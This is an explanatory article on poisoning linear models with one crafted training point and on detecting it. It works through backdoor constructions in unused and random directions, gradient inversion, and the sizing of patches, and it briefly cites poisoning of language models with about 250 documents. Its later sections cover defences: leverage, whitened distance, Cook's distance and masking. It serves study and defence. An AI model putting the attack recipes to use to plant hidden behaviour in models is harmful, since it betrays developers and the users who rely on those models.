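# Detecting and defending against a single poisoned training point in linear models

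## Linear models, poisoned points and what a defender can inspect

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker contributes one or more examples crafted to make the trained model misbehave in a way that suits the attacker. The first known attack dates from 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures of computer worms, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Researchers have mostly measured the attacker's power by the share of the training set that is poisoned. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), classes anything up to 10% of the data as a small amount of poison.

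In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single crafted example can plant hidden behaviour in a linear model. They state that they did not study whether a defender could detect it. Linear models are convenient for studying this question because their training can be written in a few lines of algebra.

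### Linear classifiers and linear regressors

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. If the vector x holds the d features of an input and the vector w holds the d weights, the output is the dot product w·x. A linear regressor uses this number as its prediction, for example of a price or a temperature. A linear classifier uses only the sign of the output to choose between two classes. It predicts the label +1 if the output is zero or more and −1 if it is below zero.

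A spam filter can work this way. Suppose that it checks an email for just three words, "prize", "meeting" and "invoice", and that each feature is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Real filters have used the same scheme with far more features. *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (2010) describes a linear filter for web pages with a million present-or-absent features. The invented filter here has three training emails:

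| Email | "prize" | "meeting" | "invoice" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 (spam) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 (not spam) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 (not spam) |

Training finds weights that fit these labels. A loss function measures how badly the model does on one example. Two losses matter below.

The squared loss is (w·x − y)², where y is the label. It grows with the distance between output and label in either direction, so it suits regression, though people also use it for classification. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·w·x). It is zero when the output is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and it grows linearly as the output falls below that margin. For a spam email with the label +1, an output of 0.5 gives a squared loss of 0.25 and a hinge loss of 0.5. An output of 3 gives a squared loss of 4, because it is 2 away from the label, and a hinge loss of zero.

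Training on the losses alone can produce very large weights that fit accidents of the data. L2 regularisation counters this by adding half the squared length of the weight vector to the quantity that training minimises. With the squared loss, the full objective (the ridge objective) is

½|w|² + (C/2)·Σ(w·x − y)²

and with the hinge loss it is

½|w|² + C·Σmax(0, 1 − y·w·x)

where the sums run over all training examples. The constant C sets the balance. A small C keeps the weights close to zero whatever the labels are, and a large C gives the data the upper hand. (Peinemann and colleagues print the squared objective without the ½ in front of the sum, but the gradient that they give belongs to the version above.)

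With the squared loss and C = 1, the best weights for the three emails are 0.46 for "prize", −0.69 for "meeting" and 0.08 for "invoice". At C = 0.1 they shrink to 0.09, −0.17 and 0.01. At C = 100 they are 0.98, −1.00 and 0.01, and they reproduce the labels almost exactly.

### Gradient steps

Training software usually reaches the best weights in many small steps. It starts from some w, often all zeros, and computes the gradient, a vector of slopes showing how fast the objective rises as each weight increases. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction, with the learning rate setting the size of the step, and repeats.

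Each training example contributes separately to that move. Its contribution is the per-example gradient: the change in weights that the one example would bring about at that step, before the learning rate scales it. (A mathematician would give it the opposite sign; the sign here is that of the change.) For the squared loss the per-example gradient is

C·(y − w·x)·x

and the factor y − w·x, the label minus the prediction, is the example's residual. An example that the model already predicts well has a small residual and hardly moves the weights. For the hinge loss the per-example gradient is C·y·x as long as y·w·x is below 1, and zero after that, so an example contributes either in full or not at all. With both losses the result is a multiple of x. One example can only ever move the weights along the line of its own features.

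At the first step of the toy filter, with C = 1 and all weights at zero, the two losses happen to give the same per-example gradients. Email 1 contributes (1, 0, 1), email 2 contributes (0, −1, 0) and email 3 contributes (0, −1, −1). The summed gradient is (1, −2, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are (0.1, −0.2, 0).

The weight for "invoice" has not changed, because one of the three emails raised it and another lowered it by the same amount. A defender can see both contributions in the per-example gradients, but not in the summed gradient or the new weights, where they cancel out.

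When training has converged, the contributions of the examples exactly balance the pull of the regularisation term towards zero. For the squared loss this means that

w = C·Σ(y − w·x)·x

so the final weights are themselves a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by C and by its residual. In the toy filter the final residuals are 0.46, −0.31 and −0.38, and adding up the three emails in those proportions gives back the weights above. The sum does not run backwards, though. Many different sets of emails would lead to the same three numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone which set it was.

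### Three kinds of poisoning, and an attack that needs none

A poison point is a training example that an attacker has crafted, with features x_p and label y_p. Cinà and colleagues and NIST both classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

The attacker's crudest aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy. Spam filters were early targets. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. According to NIST, the attacker got the filter to train on "spam" that contained long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, which led it to block legitimate mail. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common poisoning his team observed was similar. Attackers polluted the training data to shift the boundary between what a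 classifier accepts and what it rejects. Anyone who monitors the model's error rate will usually notice an attack that wrecks accuracy.

Targeted poisoning aims at one or a few particular inputs without affecting the others. Nelson and colleagues also used such attacks to keep victims from receiving specific emails, such as a message whose likely wording the attacker could guess. The attacker must choose the target before training but does not need to modify it afterwards.

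A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when an input carries the attacker's patch, a vector added to the input's features at test time. (Papers on image recognition often use "trigger" as the general word and reserve "patch" for a small block of pixels.) According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The attacker can reuse the same patch on inputs that nobody had seen during training. In the one-point attack, the patch is a multiple of x_p itself. Ordinary accuracy tests do little to reveal a backdoor, because held-out clean emails contain no patch and the model behaves normally on them.

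In evasion, which is easily confused with a backdoor, the attacker alters an input at test time without ever having touched the training data. In the toy filter at C = 1, email 1 has an output of 0.54, so the filter marks it as spam. If the spammer adds the word "meeting", the output falls by 0.69 to −0.15 and the email goes through, even though the filter was trained on clean data. NIST dates the first demonstrations of evasion against linear spam filters to 2004.

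Adding a vector t·w to any input changes a linear model's output by t·|w|², so every linear model with non-zero weights has vectors that flip its predictions, whether or not anyone poisoned it. A defender who searches for such a vector will always find one, so finding one is not evidence of poisoning. Backdoors differ from evasion attacks in their timing. As Cinà and colleagues point out, the attacker fixes a backdoor's patch before training, whereas an evasion attacker works out the alteration against a model that already exists.

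### Linear models that learn from strangers

Spam filters that learn from users' labels give attackers a way to poison the training data. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, trained a linear filter at Yahoo! Research with the squared loss on emails from a collection of 3.2 million, each labelled spam or not spam by one of 433,167 users. Because most people rarely label anything, the system combined each user's personal weights with global weights shared by everyone, so one user's label could change how another user's mail was filtered. The collection contained 40 million distinct words. Spammers were already misspelling words on purpose, because filters with limited memory discarded rare words.

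Developers today more often fit a small classifier on top of a large neural network. They download a network that someone else has trained, freeze it, and use it only to turn each image or text into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. Cinà and colleagues treat this as one of the standard settings for poisoning, because the examples used to train the classifier often come from outside sources that the developer cannot vouch for. If the classifier is linear, everything above applies to it, with x now standing for the network's output.

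A stranger's control over x differs between the two cases. The sender of an email can include any word, but with present-or-absent features no entry of x can exceed 1, so an email with k distinct words has a feature vector of length √k. Someone who uploads a photograph controls the pixels, and the frozen network computes x from them. Peinemann and colleagues assume in their proofs that the attacker sets x_p directly, to any length and in any direction, which neither stranger can do.

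Language models train on far more data from strangers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

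### What a defender may hold

"Can a defender detect the poison point?" is an incomplete question until someone says what the defender has to look at. Cinà and colleagues list four assets: the training data, a separate set of clean examples, control over the training procedure, and the model's parameters. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, add the defender who can do no more than send the model queries. Control over training matters for detection mainly because it lets the defender record what happens at each step, so the list for present purposes is this:

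| What the defender holds | Who is likely to hold it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | A team that trains its own model | Knowledge of which examples are honest |
| A clean reference set: examples that the defender trusts | A team that gathered or checked some data itself | The suspect examples |
| A log of gradients | A team that recorded its own training run | Individual contributions, if the log has only sums |
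| The final weights | Anyone who downloads the model | The examples that produced the weights |
| Query access | A customer of a hosted service | Everything except the outputs for inputs the customer tries |

Most real defenders have some combination of these. A company that trains its own spam filter can have all five, although building a clean reference set takes work. Abbasi and colleagues list limited access to trusted examples as a practical constraint on any defence. Someone who downloads the filter has the weights, can run as many queries as they like, and may have a few trusted emails of their own.

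A defender who has the training data and the weights from each step doesn't need a log of gradients for a linear model, because the formulas above give every per-example gradient from x, y and w. The log is more useful when the defender can't see the data. In federated learning, for example, many devices train on their own data and send a central server only their updates to the model, so the server's operator sees the updates but not the emails used to compute them.

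The choice of defence depends on what the defender can inspect or control. Data sanitisation, which removes suspicious examples before training, requires access to the data. Limiting the influence of any one example during training requires control of the training procedure, but the defender doesn't need to know which example is poisoned. Inspecting a model for a backdoor requires access to its weights, or at least the ability to query it.

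Two people inspecting the same poisoned model may not be equally able to detect the poisoning. The most direct check is to train the model with and without a suspect example and compare the weights. The company that trained the filter can do this quickly, but a customer who has only the weights cannot, because they don't have the training data.

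## How one training point leaves an imprint on a direction

Suppose the toy spam filter also checks for two made-up words, "florbit" and "quenzle", which no honest email contains. Neither word appears in the three training emails, so training on those emails gives both words a weight of zero.

A spammer now gets a fourth email into the training set. It contains only the two made-up words and is labeled −1 (not spam). With the squared loss and C = 1, retraining leaves the weights for "prize", "meeting" and "invoice" unchanged and gives each made-up word a weight of −0.33. Email 1 had an output of 0.54 and went to the spam folder. If the spammer adds both made-up words to it, the output falls to −0.13 and the email goes through.

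The poison point's imprint is the component it adds to the trained weights. Here the imprint is −0.33 on each of two words, a multiple of the poison email's feature vector.

### The size of the imprint in an unused direction

An unused direction is one in which every honest example has the value zero. It can be a single feature, such as a word that no honest example contains, or a combination of features. A data set that lists every length in both metres and feet has an unused direction, because 3.28 times the length in metres minus the length in feet is always zero. A training set with fewer examples than features always has at least one unused direction.

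Let u be a unit vector in an unused direction and let the poison point be x_p = r·u, so that r is its length. Any weight vector w can be split into a part v at right angles to u and a part a·u along it. The number a is the weight that the model gives to the direction u. Three facts then simplify the ridge objective:

- The output for an honest example is v·x, because the example has no component along u.
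- The output for the poison point is a·r, because the poison has no component anywhere else.
- By Pythagoras, |w|² = |v|² + a².

The objective therefore falls into two brackets, with the sum running over the honest examples only:

[½|v|² + (C/2)·Σ(v·x − y)²] + [½a² + (C/2)·(a·r − y_p)²]

The first bracket contains only v and the second only a, so training can minimise each one separately. The slope of the second bracket is a + C·r·(a·r − y_p), and it is zero when

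a = C·r·y_p / (1 + C·r²)

The hinge objective splits in the same way. If y_p = 1, the poison pulls a upwards with a constant force of C·r for as long as its output a·r is below 1, and then stops pulling. The regularisation term pulls a back towards zero with a force of a. Either the two forces balance at a = C·r, or a reaches 1/r first and stays there, so

a = min(C·r, 1/r)

With C = 1 and y_p = 1, the two formulas give these values:

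| Length of poison, r | Weight along u (ridge) | Output for the poison (ridge) | Patch length that adds 1 to the output (ridge) | Weight along u (hinge) | Patch length that adds 1 to the output (hinge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Under both losses, the imprint is largest at r = 1/√C. Beyond that length, a longer poison leaves a smaller imprint, because an example contributes to the final weights in proportion to both its residual and its length. A poison of length 3 ends with a residual of 0.1, and one of length 10 with a residual of about 0.01. The second is about three times as long but has a tenth of the residual, so it contributes about a third as much to the weights.

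The model fits the longer poison more closely, as the third column shows. The poison's leverage is the share of the prediction that comes from its own label, here C·r²/(1 + C·r²). But the closer fit doesn't help an attacker who wants to change other inputs with a short patch, and who does best with r = 1/√C. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can add a patch of any length.

The conditions in the first version of Peinemann and colleagues' paper agree with this form of the imprint, though they do not write it out this way. For a classifier and an unused direction, they require r to be greater than 1/√C, the length at which the hinge formula brings the poison's output to 1. For a regressor, they require r to be greater than √(φ(1−φ))/(φ√C) for the output to come within φ of a label of 1. With φ = 0.1 and C = 1, that length is 3, and the corresponding output in the table is 0.9.

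Neither condition depends on n, so if the attacker knows of an unused direction, a poison of the same modest length works whether there are a thousand honest examples or a billion.

Present-or-absent features can still limit the attack, because each made-up word counts only once per email. The patch can therefore be x_p but not twice x_p. A poison email with k made-up words then lowers the output by C·k/(1 + C·k), which is always less than 1, so spam with an output of 1 or more would still be blocked however many made-up words the spammer used. A filter that counts repeated words doesn't have this protection.

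### Why the poisoned and clean models agree on clean inputs

The two brackets also explain why the honest words kept their weights in the toy filter. Peinemann and colleagues prove the general result for both losses in three steps.

First, the bracket that contains v is the objective for training on the honest examples alone, restricted to weight vectors with no component along u.

Second, that restriction does not exclude the best clean model. Adding a component along u to the clean model would not change the output or the loss on any honest point, but it would lengthen the weight vector and so raise the regularisation term. The best clean model therefore has no component along u, and it is also the best solution of the first bracket.

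The poisoned weights are therefore the clean weights plus a·u. A clean input has the value zero along u, so the a·u term adds nothing and the two models give exactly the same output, whatever r, C and the poison's label are.

Many programs for training linear classifiers, such as the LIBLINEAR library, solve a "dual" problem instead of minimising the hinge objective directly. Both problems have the same optimal weights, so the result also applies to these programs.

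In the first version of the paper, the researchers checked the proof by adding a feature to each data set and setting it to zero for every honest example. They trained one model with the poison point and one without, then compared their predictions on 100 random test inputs. The predictions were identical to two decimal places in every setting.

Because the outputs are identical, no accuracy test on clean data can tell the two models apart, however large it is.

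The proof assumes that the direction is unused in all clean data, including the inputs the model receives after training. A word missing from the training emails may still appear in a legitimate email later. The poisoned filter would then treat that email differently from how a clean filter would, and someone might notice.

### Random directions

An attacker who cannot see the data may not know of a direction that the data leaves unused, and there may not be one. Peinemann and colleagues show that a randomly chosen direction also works if the poison vector is long enough.

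Their attacker needs to know only the number of honest examples n, the learning algorithm, the constant C, a length R that no honest example exceeds, and a range from −B to B that contains the model's outputs for clean inputs. The attacker never sees an honest example. To attack a regressor, the attacker must also query the poisoned model, because the aim is to push the output to an exact value and the right multiple of x_p depends on the current output.

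A random direction works because in high dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so if the vector points in a random direction in d dimensions, each squared component averages 1/d. The cosine of its angle to any one honest example is therefore typically about 1/√d, which is 0.13 for d = 57 and 0.01 for d = 10,000.

The attacker needs all n honest examples to be nearly at right angles to the poison at once, so the proof uses a larger number, τ, chosen so that every one of the n cosines is very likely to lie between −τ and τ. The theorem for classifiers then requires

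r > ½·(n·τ·R + √(n²·τ²·R² + 4/C))

The proof compares the forces on the model along x_p. Suppose training ended with an output below 1 for the poison. The poison would still pull with a force of C·r², while the honest examples could pull the other way with a force of at most C·n·τ·R·r, and the regularisation term with a force of less than 1. These forces must balance at the end of training, but they cannot if r exceeds the bound. In that case, the output for the poison must be at least 1.

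The attacker then uses B·x_p as the patch. Adding it to any input raises the output by at least B. No clean input has an output below −B, so every patched input has an output of at least zero. If τ is zero, the bound shrinks to 1/√C, the same as for an unused direction.

The bound on the poison's length is very large for ordinary data sets. The training half of Spambase, a public collection of emails with 57 features each, has about 2,000 examples. For n = 2,000 and d = 57, the paper's formula gives a probability of about 99.9% that all 2,000 cosines stay within τ = 0.6. With C = 1 and R = 1, the poison must be longer than ½·(1,200 + √(1,200² + 4)), or just over 1,200 times the length of the longest honest example. An attacker who accepts a 95% chance can use τ ≈ 0.52, but the poison must still be about 1,050 times that length. The patch is B times as long as the poison.

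More dimensions help the attacker, but slowly. By a rough calculation, data with 2,000 honest examples would need about a hundred million dimensions before the theorem allows a poison no longer than the longest honest example at the same 99.9% probability.

The theorem gives a length at which a poison is certain to work, but a shorter one may also work, so this large number does not show that a poison in a random direction would be easy to notice. The proof assumes that every honest example has the maximum length, lies at the worst allowed angle and pulls against the poison. Honest examples usually point both ways along a random direction, and under the hinge loss, those that the model classifies with a comfortable margin do not pull at all.

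For the squared loss it is possible to work out how much room this leaves. Let s be the sum of the squared values (x·u)² over the honest examples. The standard formula for adding one example to a ridge regression implies that the poison's own label decides at least a share of

C·r² / (1 + C·s + C·r²)

of the model's prediction for the poison. What the clean model would have predicted decides the rest. In an unused direction s is zero, and the formula gives the outputs in the table above. In a random direction s is on average no more than n·R²/d, or about 35 for the example with R = 1. The poison's label then decides at least half of the prediction at r = 6 and at least nine-tenths at r = 18. The paper's theorem for regressors, with B = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, asks for a length of about 24,000.

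When honest data do use the direction, the poisoned and clean models no longer agree exactly. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned model's expected error on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times its expected error on a mixture of clean data and poison, in which the poison has a share of 1/n. For n = 2,000 the factor is 1.0005. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because clean data make up almost all of the mixture and the two errors could hardly differ by much. The bound also does not compare either error with that of a model trained without the poison, so that comparison has to come from experiments.

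### What full knowledge of the data adds

Hoang (2024) proved in *The poison of dimensionality* that an attacker who knows every honest example can use one point to give an undefended linear or logistic regression any weights the attacker chooses. (Logistic regression is a classifier that outputs a probability.) The result is a preliminary to a theorem about robust ways of averaging gradients.

The proof relies on what Hoang calls gradient inversion. The attacker picks the target weights and sums the gradients that the honest examples would produce at those weights. The attacker then designs one example whose gradient cancels that sum exactly. The total gradient at the target is then zero, and because the loss has no false minima, training ends there.

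Suppose an attacker wants the toy filter to have the weights −1 for "prize", 1 for "meeting" and 0 for "invoice", which would roughly reverse its behaviour. With C = 1, each email's pull is its residual times its features, and at those weights the pulls of the three honest emails add up to (2, −4, 0). At the end of training, the pulls of all the emails, including the poison, must add up to the weights (−1, 1, 0), because the regularisation term pulls back by exactly that much. The poison must therefore contribute (−3, 5, 0). A poison with the features (−3, 5, 0) and the label 9 does this, because the target weights give it an output of 8 and so a residual of 1.

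No email could have those features, since its count for the word "prize" would be minus three. Hoang notes that real features are often bounded, as with image pixels, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and that bounding the features prevents gradient inversion, so a single point can't move the weights to arbitrary values. The pulls from the honest examples add up over the whole data set, and one example of limited size usually can't cancel them.

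For linear regression, the defender has to limit the length of x and also either limit the labels or rule out negative features. With only a limit on length, the attacker could divide the features by 10, to (−0.3, 0.5, 0), and raise the label to 10.8. The residual would then be 10 and the contribution would be the same as before. In logistic regression, a limit on length is enough because the residual can never exceed 1.

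Hoang's construction also explains why the attacker in the unused-direction case needs to know so little. Suppose the attacker's target is the clean weights plus a component a·u along an unused direction. The extra component doesn't change the model's output on any honest example, so the honest examples pull exactly as they do on the clean model, and those pulls already balance the regularisation of the clean weights. The poison only has to balance the regularisation of a·u. The honest data therefore drop out of the calculation, and solving for the poison's label gives the ridge formula for the imprint again.

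### The experiments

Peinemann and colleagues changed their experiments between versions of their paper. In the first version, from 2025, they ran a principal component analysis on each data set to find the directions in which the data vary most and least. They then placed the poison in the direction of least variance rather than in a random one. This requires much more knowledge of the data than the attacker in the later theorem has.

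They trained linear models with C = 1 on half of each data set, tested them on the other half, and repeated this for five random splits. For the two classification tasks the poison had a length of 10:

| Data set | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, poisoned model | Patch succeeds on clean model | Patch succeeds on poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam emails) | 82.89% | 81.81% | 18.33% | 100% |
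| Phishing (fraudulent websites) | 92.47% | 92.37% | 0.02% | 100% |

On Spambase, the variance along the direction of least variance was only 0.0004. If the values along that direction centre on zero, the squared values for about 2,300 honest emails add up to about 1, while the poison's squared length is 100.

In clean Spambase models, the patch flipped the predictions for an average of 18.33% of inputs. The standard deviation over the five runs was 36.65, twice the mean, which is consistent with the patch flipping about 92% of the inputs in one run and none in the other four. A clean model usually has some small weight in a direction that is not completely unused, and a long patch in that direction will flip predictions whenever the weight has the sign that the attacker wants. The poison point makes the attack reliable, so it no longer depends on which sign a clean model happens to learn.

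The first version also covered two regression tasks, with a poison of length 1. On Parkinsons, where the model predicts patients' motor impairment from voice recordings, the mean squared error on clean data was 0.165 for the clean model and 0.166 for the poisoned one. With the patch added, the mean squared distance from the attacker's chosen value was 3.852 for the clean model and 0.000 for the poisoned one.

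The August 2026 version uses random directions, in line with its theorem, and covers seven data sets: the four from the first version (the last is Abalone, on the age of shellfish), Covertype, and the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. The researchers report that the backdoor can succeed every time with poison points far shorter than the theorem requires, and that they saw no loss of performance on clean data.

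On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, the poison was no longer than R, the length of the longest honest example, so a filter that discarded only examples longer than R would have let it through. The poison may have been this short partly because most honest examples are much shorter than R and so counteract it far less than the proof allows for.

Neither set of experiments tested the poison against a defence. In the 2026 version, Peinemann and colleagues write, "We explicitly do not study the undetectability or stealthiness of our attack". They describe evading outlier filters and designing provably undetectable poison as separate goals that remain open.

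## The view that an effective point must be a visible outlier

Statisticians looked for single data points with too much influence long before data poisoning was a concern. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases better than the overall relationships in the data. The tools that came out of this work, called regression diagnostics, suggest that an effective poison point can't stay hidden. One example among thousands can change a model much only if few other examples lie near it, and a defender who holds the training data can measure how isolated it is.

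### Leverage

Leverage, the share of a prediction that comes from the example's own label, was C·r²/(1 + C·r²) for a poison in an unused direction. The general version for ridge regression starts from the matrix

A = XᵀX + I/C

where X is the table of honest examples, with one row for each, and I is the identity matrix. For any unit vector u, the number uᵀAu is the sum of the squared honest values along u, plus 1/C. It measures how firmly the honest examples and the regularisation together hold the model's weight in that direction. For a poison point x_p, let

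s = x_pᵀA⁻¹x_p and h = s/(1 + s)

If the poison lies along one of the data's principal directions (the perpendicular axes found by principal component analysis), s is r² divided by uᵀAu. So s is large if the poison vector is long or if the clean data vary little in that direction.

The number h is the poison's leverage, and a few lines of algebra show why. At the end of training, the pulls of the examples balance the regularisation. For the clean model this means that A·w = Xᵀy, where y lists the honest labels. The poison adds one more pull, so the poisoned weights w′ satisfy

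A·w′ = Xᵀy + (y_p − w′·x_p)·x_p

Subtracting the clean equation and multiplying by A⁻¹ gives the change in the weights:

w′ − w = (y_p − w′·x_p)·A⁻¹x_p

Now let p be the clean model's prediction for the poison, w·x_p, and let p′ be the poisoned model's prediction, w′·x_p. Taking the dot product of both sides with x_p gives p′ − p = s·(y_p − p′), and solving for p′ gives

p′ = (1 − h)·p + h·y_p

The prediction at the poisoned point is a weighted average of the clean model's prediction, p, and the attacker's label, y_p, with the point's leverage as the weight on the label. With a leverage of 0.02, the label moves the prediction 2% of the way from p to y_p. The label almost entirely determines the prediction only if the leverage is near 1.

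Honest examples in a large data set have far lower leverage than that. Hoaglin and Welsch's *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* describes a matrix that records how much each label influences each fitted value. The leverages are its diagonal entries. They add up to at most d, roughly because d weights cannot fit more than d labels independently, so the average leverage is at most about d/n. For Spambase, with 57 features and about 2,300 training emails, that is 0.025. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch proposed in 1980 that analysts investigate any point with leverage above 2d/n, according to *Hat Matrix Diagonal*, a manual page for statistical software. For Spambase, this cut-off would be 0.05.

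Leverage depends only on the features, so a defender can compute it before training, and the attacker can't lower it by choosing a more plausible label. Comparing a point's leverage with the average requires far more examples than features. Leverage can't exceed 1, so a ceiling of d/n excludes no points once d/n reaches 1.

### Distance in standard deviations

In the later experiments of Peinemann and colleagues, a filter that removes only examples longer than any clean one would have missed the poisoned example on three of the seven data sets. But length is a poor measure of how unusual an example is, because it treats all directions alike.

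Suppose the data set that lists every length in both metres and feet gives the feet to the nearest tenth. An honest row might contain 2 metres and 6.6 feet. A row with 2 metres and 3 feet is a shorter vector, so a filter on vector length would keep it. But it differs from the relationship in the other rows by about 3.6 feet, which is more than 100 times the standard deviation of the rounding errors (0.03 feet).

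Whitened distance applies this idea to any data set. It is also called Mahalanobis distance, after P. C. Mahalanobis, who introduced it in 1936. To compute it, the defender finds the principal directions of the honest data, divides a point's offset from the mean along each direction by the honest data's standard deviation in that direction, and takes the Euclidean length of the result. This rescaling makes the honest data vary equally in every direction, so a small offset in a direction where the honest data vary little can count as much as a large offset in a direction where they vary a lot.

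Whitened distance and leverage measure nearly the same thing. If the honest data centre on zero and the poison has a whitened distance D, then s is at most D²/n, which means that

D ≥ √(n·h/(1 − h))

With 2,300 honest emails, a poisoned point with a leverage of 0.5 must be at least 48 standard deviations from the center of the data. The typical whitened distance of an honest example is about √d, or 7.5 for Spambase.

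Many published filters do not use whitened distance. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks that lower accuracy against five kinds of data sanitisation. They did not test a one-point backdoor, but the definitions of the filters show roughly how each would treat a lone poison of moderate length in a direction with little variance:

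| What the filter measures | Likely result for the lone poison |
|---|---|
| Distance from the average of its class | Keeps it, because its length is unremarkable |
| Distance along the line between the two class averages | Usually keeps it, because the poison's direction is almost at right angles to that line |
| Loss under a model trained on all the data | Keeps it if its leverage is high, because the model has learned to fit it |
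| Length outside the subspace that holds most of the variation | Probably removes it, because nearly all of its length lies outside |
| Distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour | Removes it only if that distance is larger than the usual gaps between examples |

The subspace filter comes closest to whitened distance, but it too measures ordinary length within the directions it checks. A poison that passes all five could still have leverage far above average.

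### How far out the published poison points were

For their first experiments, with a poison of length 10 in the direction of least variance, Peinemann and colleagues gave the variance along that direction. That is enough to work out the poison's whitened distance and the leverage that it would have in a ridge model with C = 1:

| | Spambase | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest examples used for training | about 2,300 | about 5,000 |
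| Variance along the poison's direction | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Poison's distance in standard deviations | 500 | 58 |
| Poison's leverage in a ridge model | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Highest possible average leverage, d/n | 0.025 | 0.006 |

In Phishing, for example, the squared honest values along the poison's direction add up to about 5,000 × 0.03 = 150. Adding 1/C gives 151, so s = 100/151 = 0.66 and h = 0.66/1.66 = 0.40. These leverages assume that the honest values centre on zero along that direction, and are lower if they don't.

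The researchers trained both classifiers with the hinge loss, for which leverage has no exact counterpart. A clean example outside the margin contributes nothing to the gradient, so the prediction is not a fixed weighted average of labels. The figures of 0.98 and 0.40 come from a ridge model trained on the same data. The distances of 500 and 58 standard deviations do not depend on the loss, and a defender who looked along these directions would almost certainly notice either point.

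If the attacker picks a random direction, as in the later version of the attack, the poisoned point will still typically have a component along the directions in which the honest data varies little. A random vector of length 10 in 57 dimensions typically has a component of about 10/√57, or 1.3, along any given axis. Along the direction of least variance in the Spambase data, that is 66 standard deviations. To avoid such directions, the attacker would need some knowledge of the honest data.

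The Phishing result weakens the claim that an effective poison needs a leverage near 1. The patch succeeded on every input, although the poison's leverage was probably well below 1. The patch only has to push a classifier's output across zero to change the prediction, and an attacker can make up for a weak imprint with a longer patch.

That patch then becomes conspicuous itself. Suppose that the clean model's output for the poison is zero and that y_p = 1. In ridge regression, a patch along x_p needs a whitened length of at least

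√n / √(h·(1 − h))

to add 1 to the output of an input. No patch in another direction can gain that much from the poison with a smaller whitened length. For 2,300 honest examples, the bound works out as follows:

| Poison's leverage | Smallest distance of the poison, in standard deviations | Smallest length of the patch, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 482 |

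At a leverage of 0.01, the poison looks like any honest email, since honest emails are typically 7.5 standard deviations from the mean. But the patched emails would be hundreds of standard deviations from anything in the training data. A defender could still notice the attack by screening the inputs the model receives after training, but not by checking only the training set.

### Deleting one example at a time

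Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, turned the comparison between training with and without a suspect example into a single number for ordinary least-squares regression. Cook's distance measures how far the fitted weights move when one example goes, relative to the statistical uncertainty in those weights. It seems to require a separate regression for every example, but Cook showed that one fit to the full data is enough:

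Cook's distance = (t²/d) · h/(1 − h)

Here t is the studentised residual, which is the example's residual divided by its standard error. A large t means that the label is surprising given the features, while a large h means that the features are unusual. Either can make an example influential. Cook illustrated this with four invented data points:

| Studentised residual, t | Leverage, h | t² · h/(1 − h) |
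|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1.7 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 5.2 | 0.25 | 9 |

Deleting any one of the four points would move the weights the same distance. In a model with three weights and 27 examples, that deletion would move the weights to the edge of their 95% confidence region. Yet an analyst who looked only at residuals would see nothing odd about the point with a leverage of 0.9.

Cook found the same thing in real data, using a regression of US employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest studentised residual was 1956, but deleting 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, moved the weights the most. That year did not have the largest leverage either.

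A successful poison also tends to have a small residual, because the model has learned its label. The earlier example of length 10 in an unused direction had a residual of 0.01 and a leverage of 0.99. Dividing the residual by 1 − h gives the residual that the poison would have had if the model had never trained on it, which here is 1, the whole of the label. A defender can do this calculation for every training example without retraining once. (Influence scores extend the idea to other losses and models.)

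Cook noted that the distance is undefined when only one example supplies information about some direction. An unregularised regression fits that example exactly, so its leverage is 1 and the formula divides by zero. This happens with a poison in an unused direction, and the defender should then treat the leverage of 1 as the warning sign. Ridge regression avoids the division by zero because the 1/C in the matrix A keeps leverage below 1.

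None of these measures shows intent. *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (Welsch and Kuh, 1977) left the analyst to decide whether a flagged point was either unusual and helpful, or harmful enough to need correcting or deleting.

### Why a lone poison cannot hide behind others

Deleting one example at a time can fail when two or more outliers hide one another, a well-known weakness that statisticians call masking. If the training set contains one copy of the poison of length 10 in the unused direction, deleting it lowers the model's output for the poison from 0.990 to zero. If the attacker adds a second copy, the output rises to 0.995, and deleting one copy lowers it only to 0.990 because the model still trains on the other.

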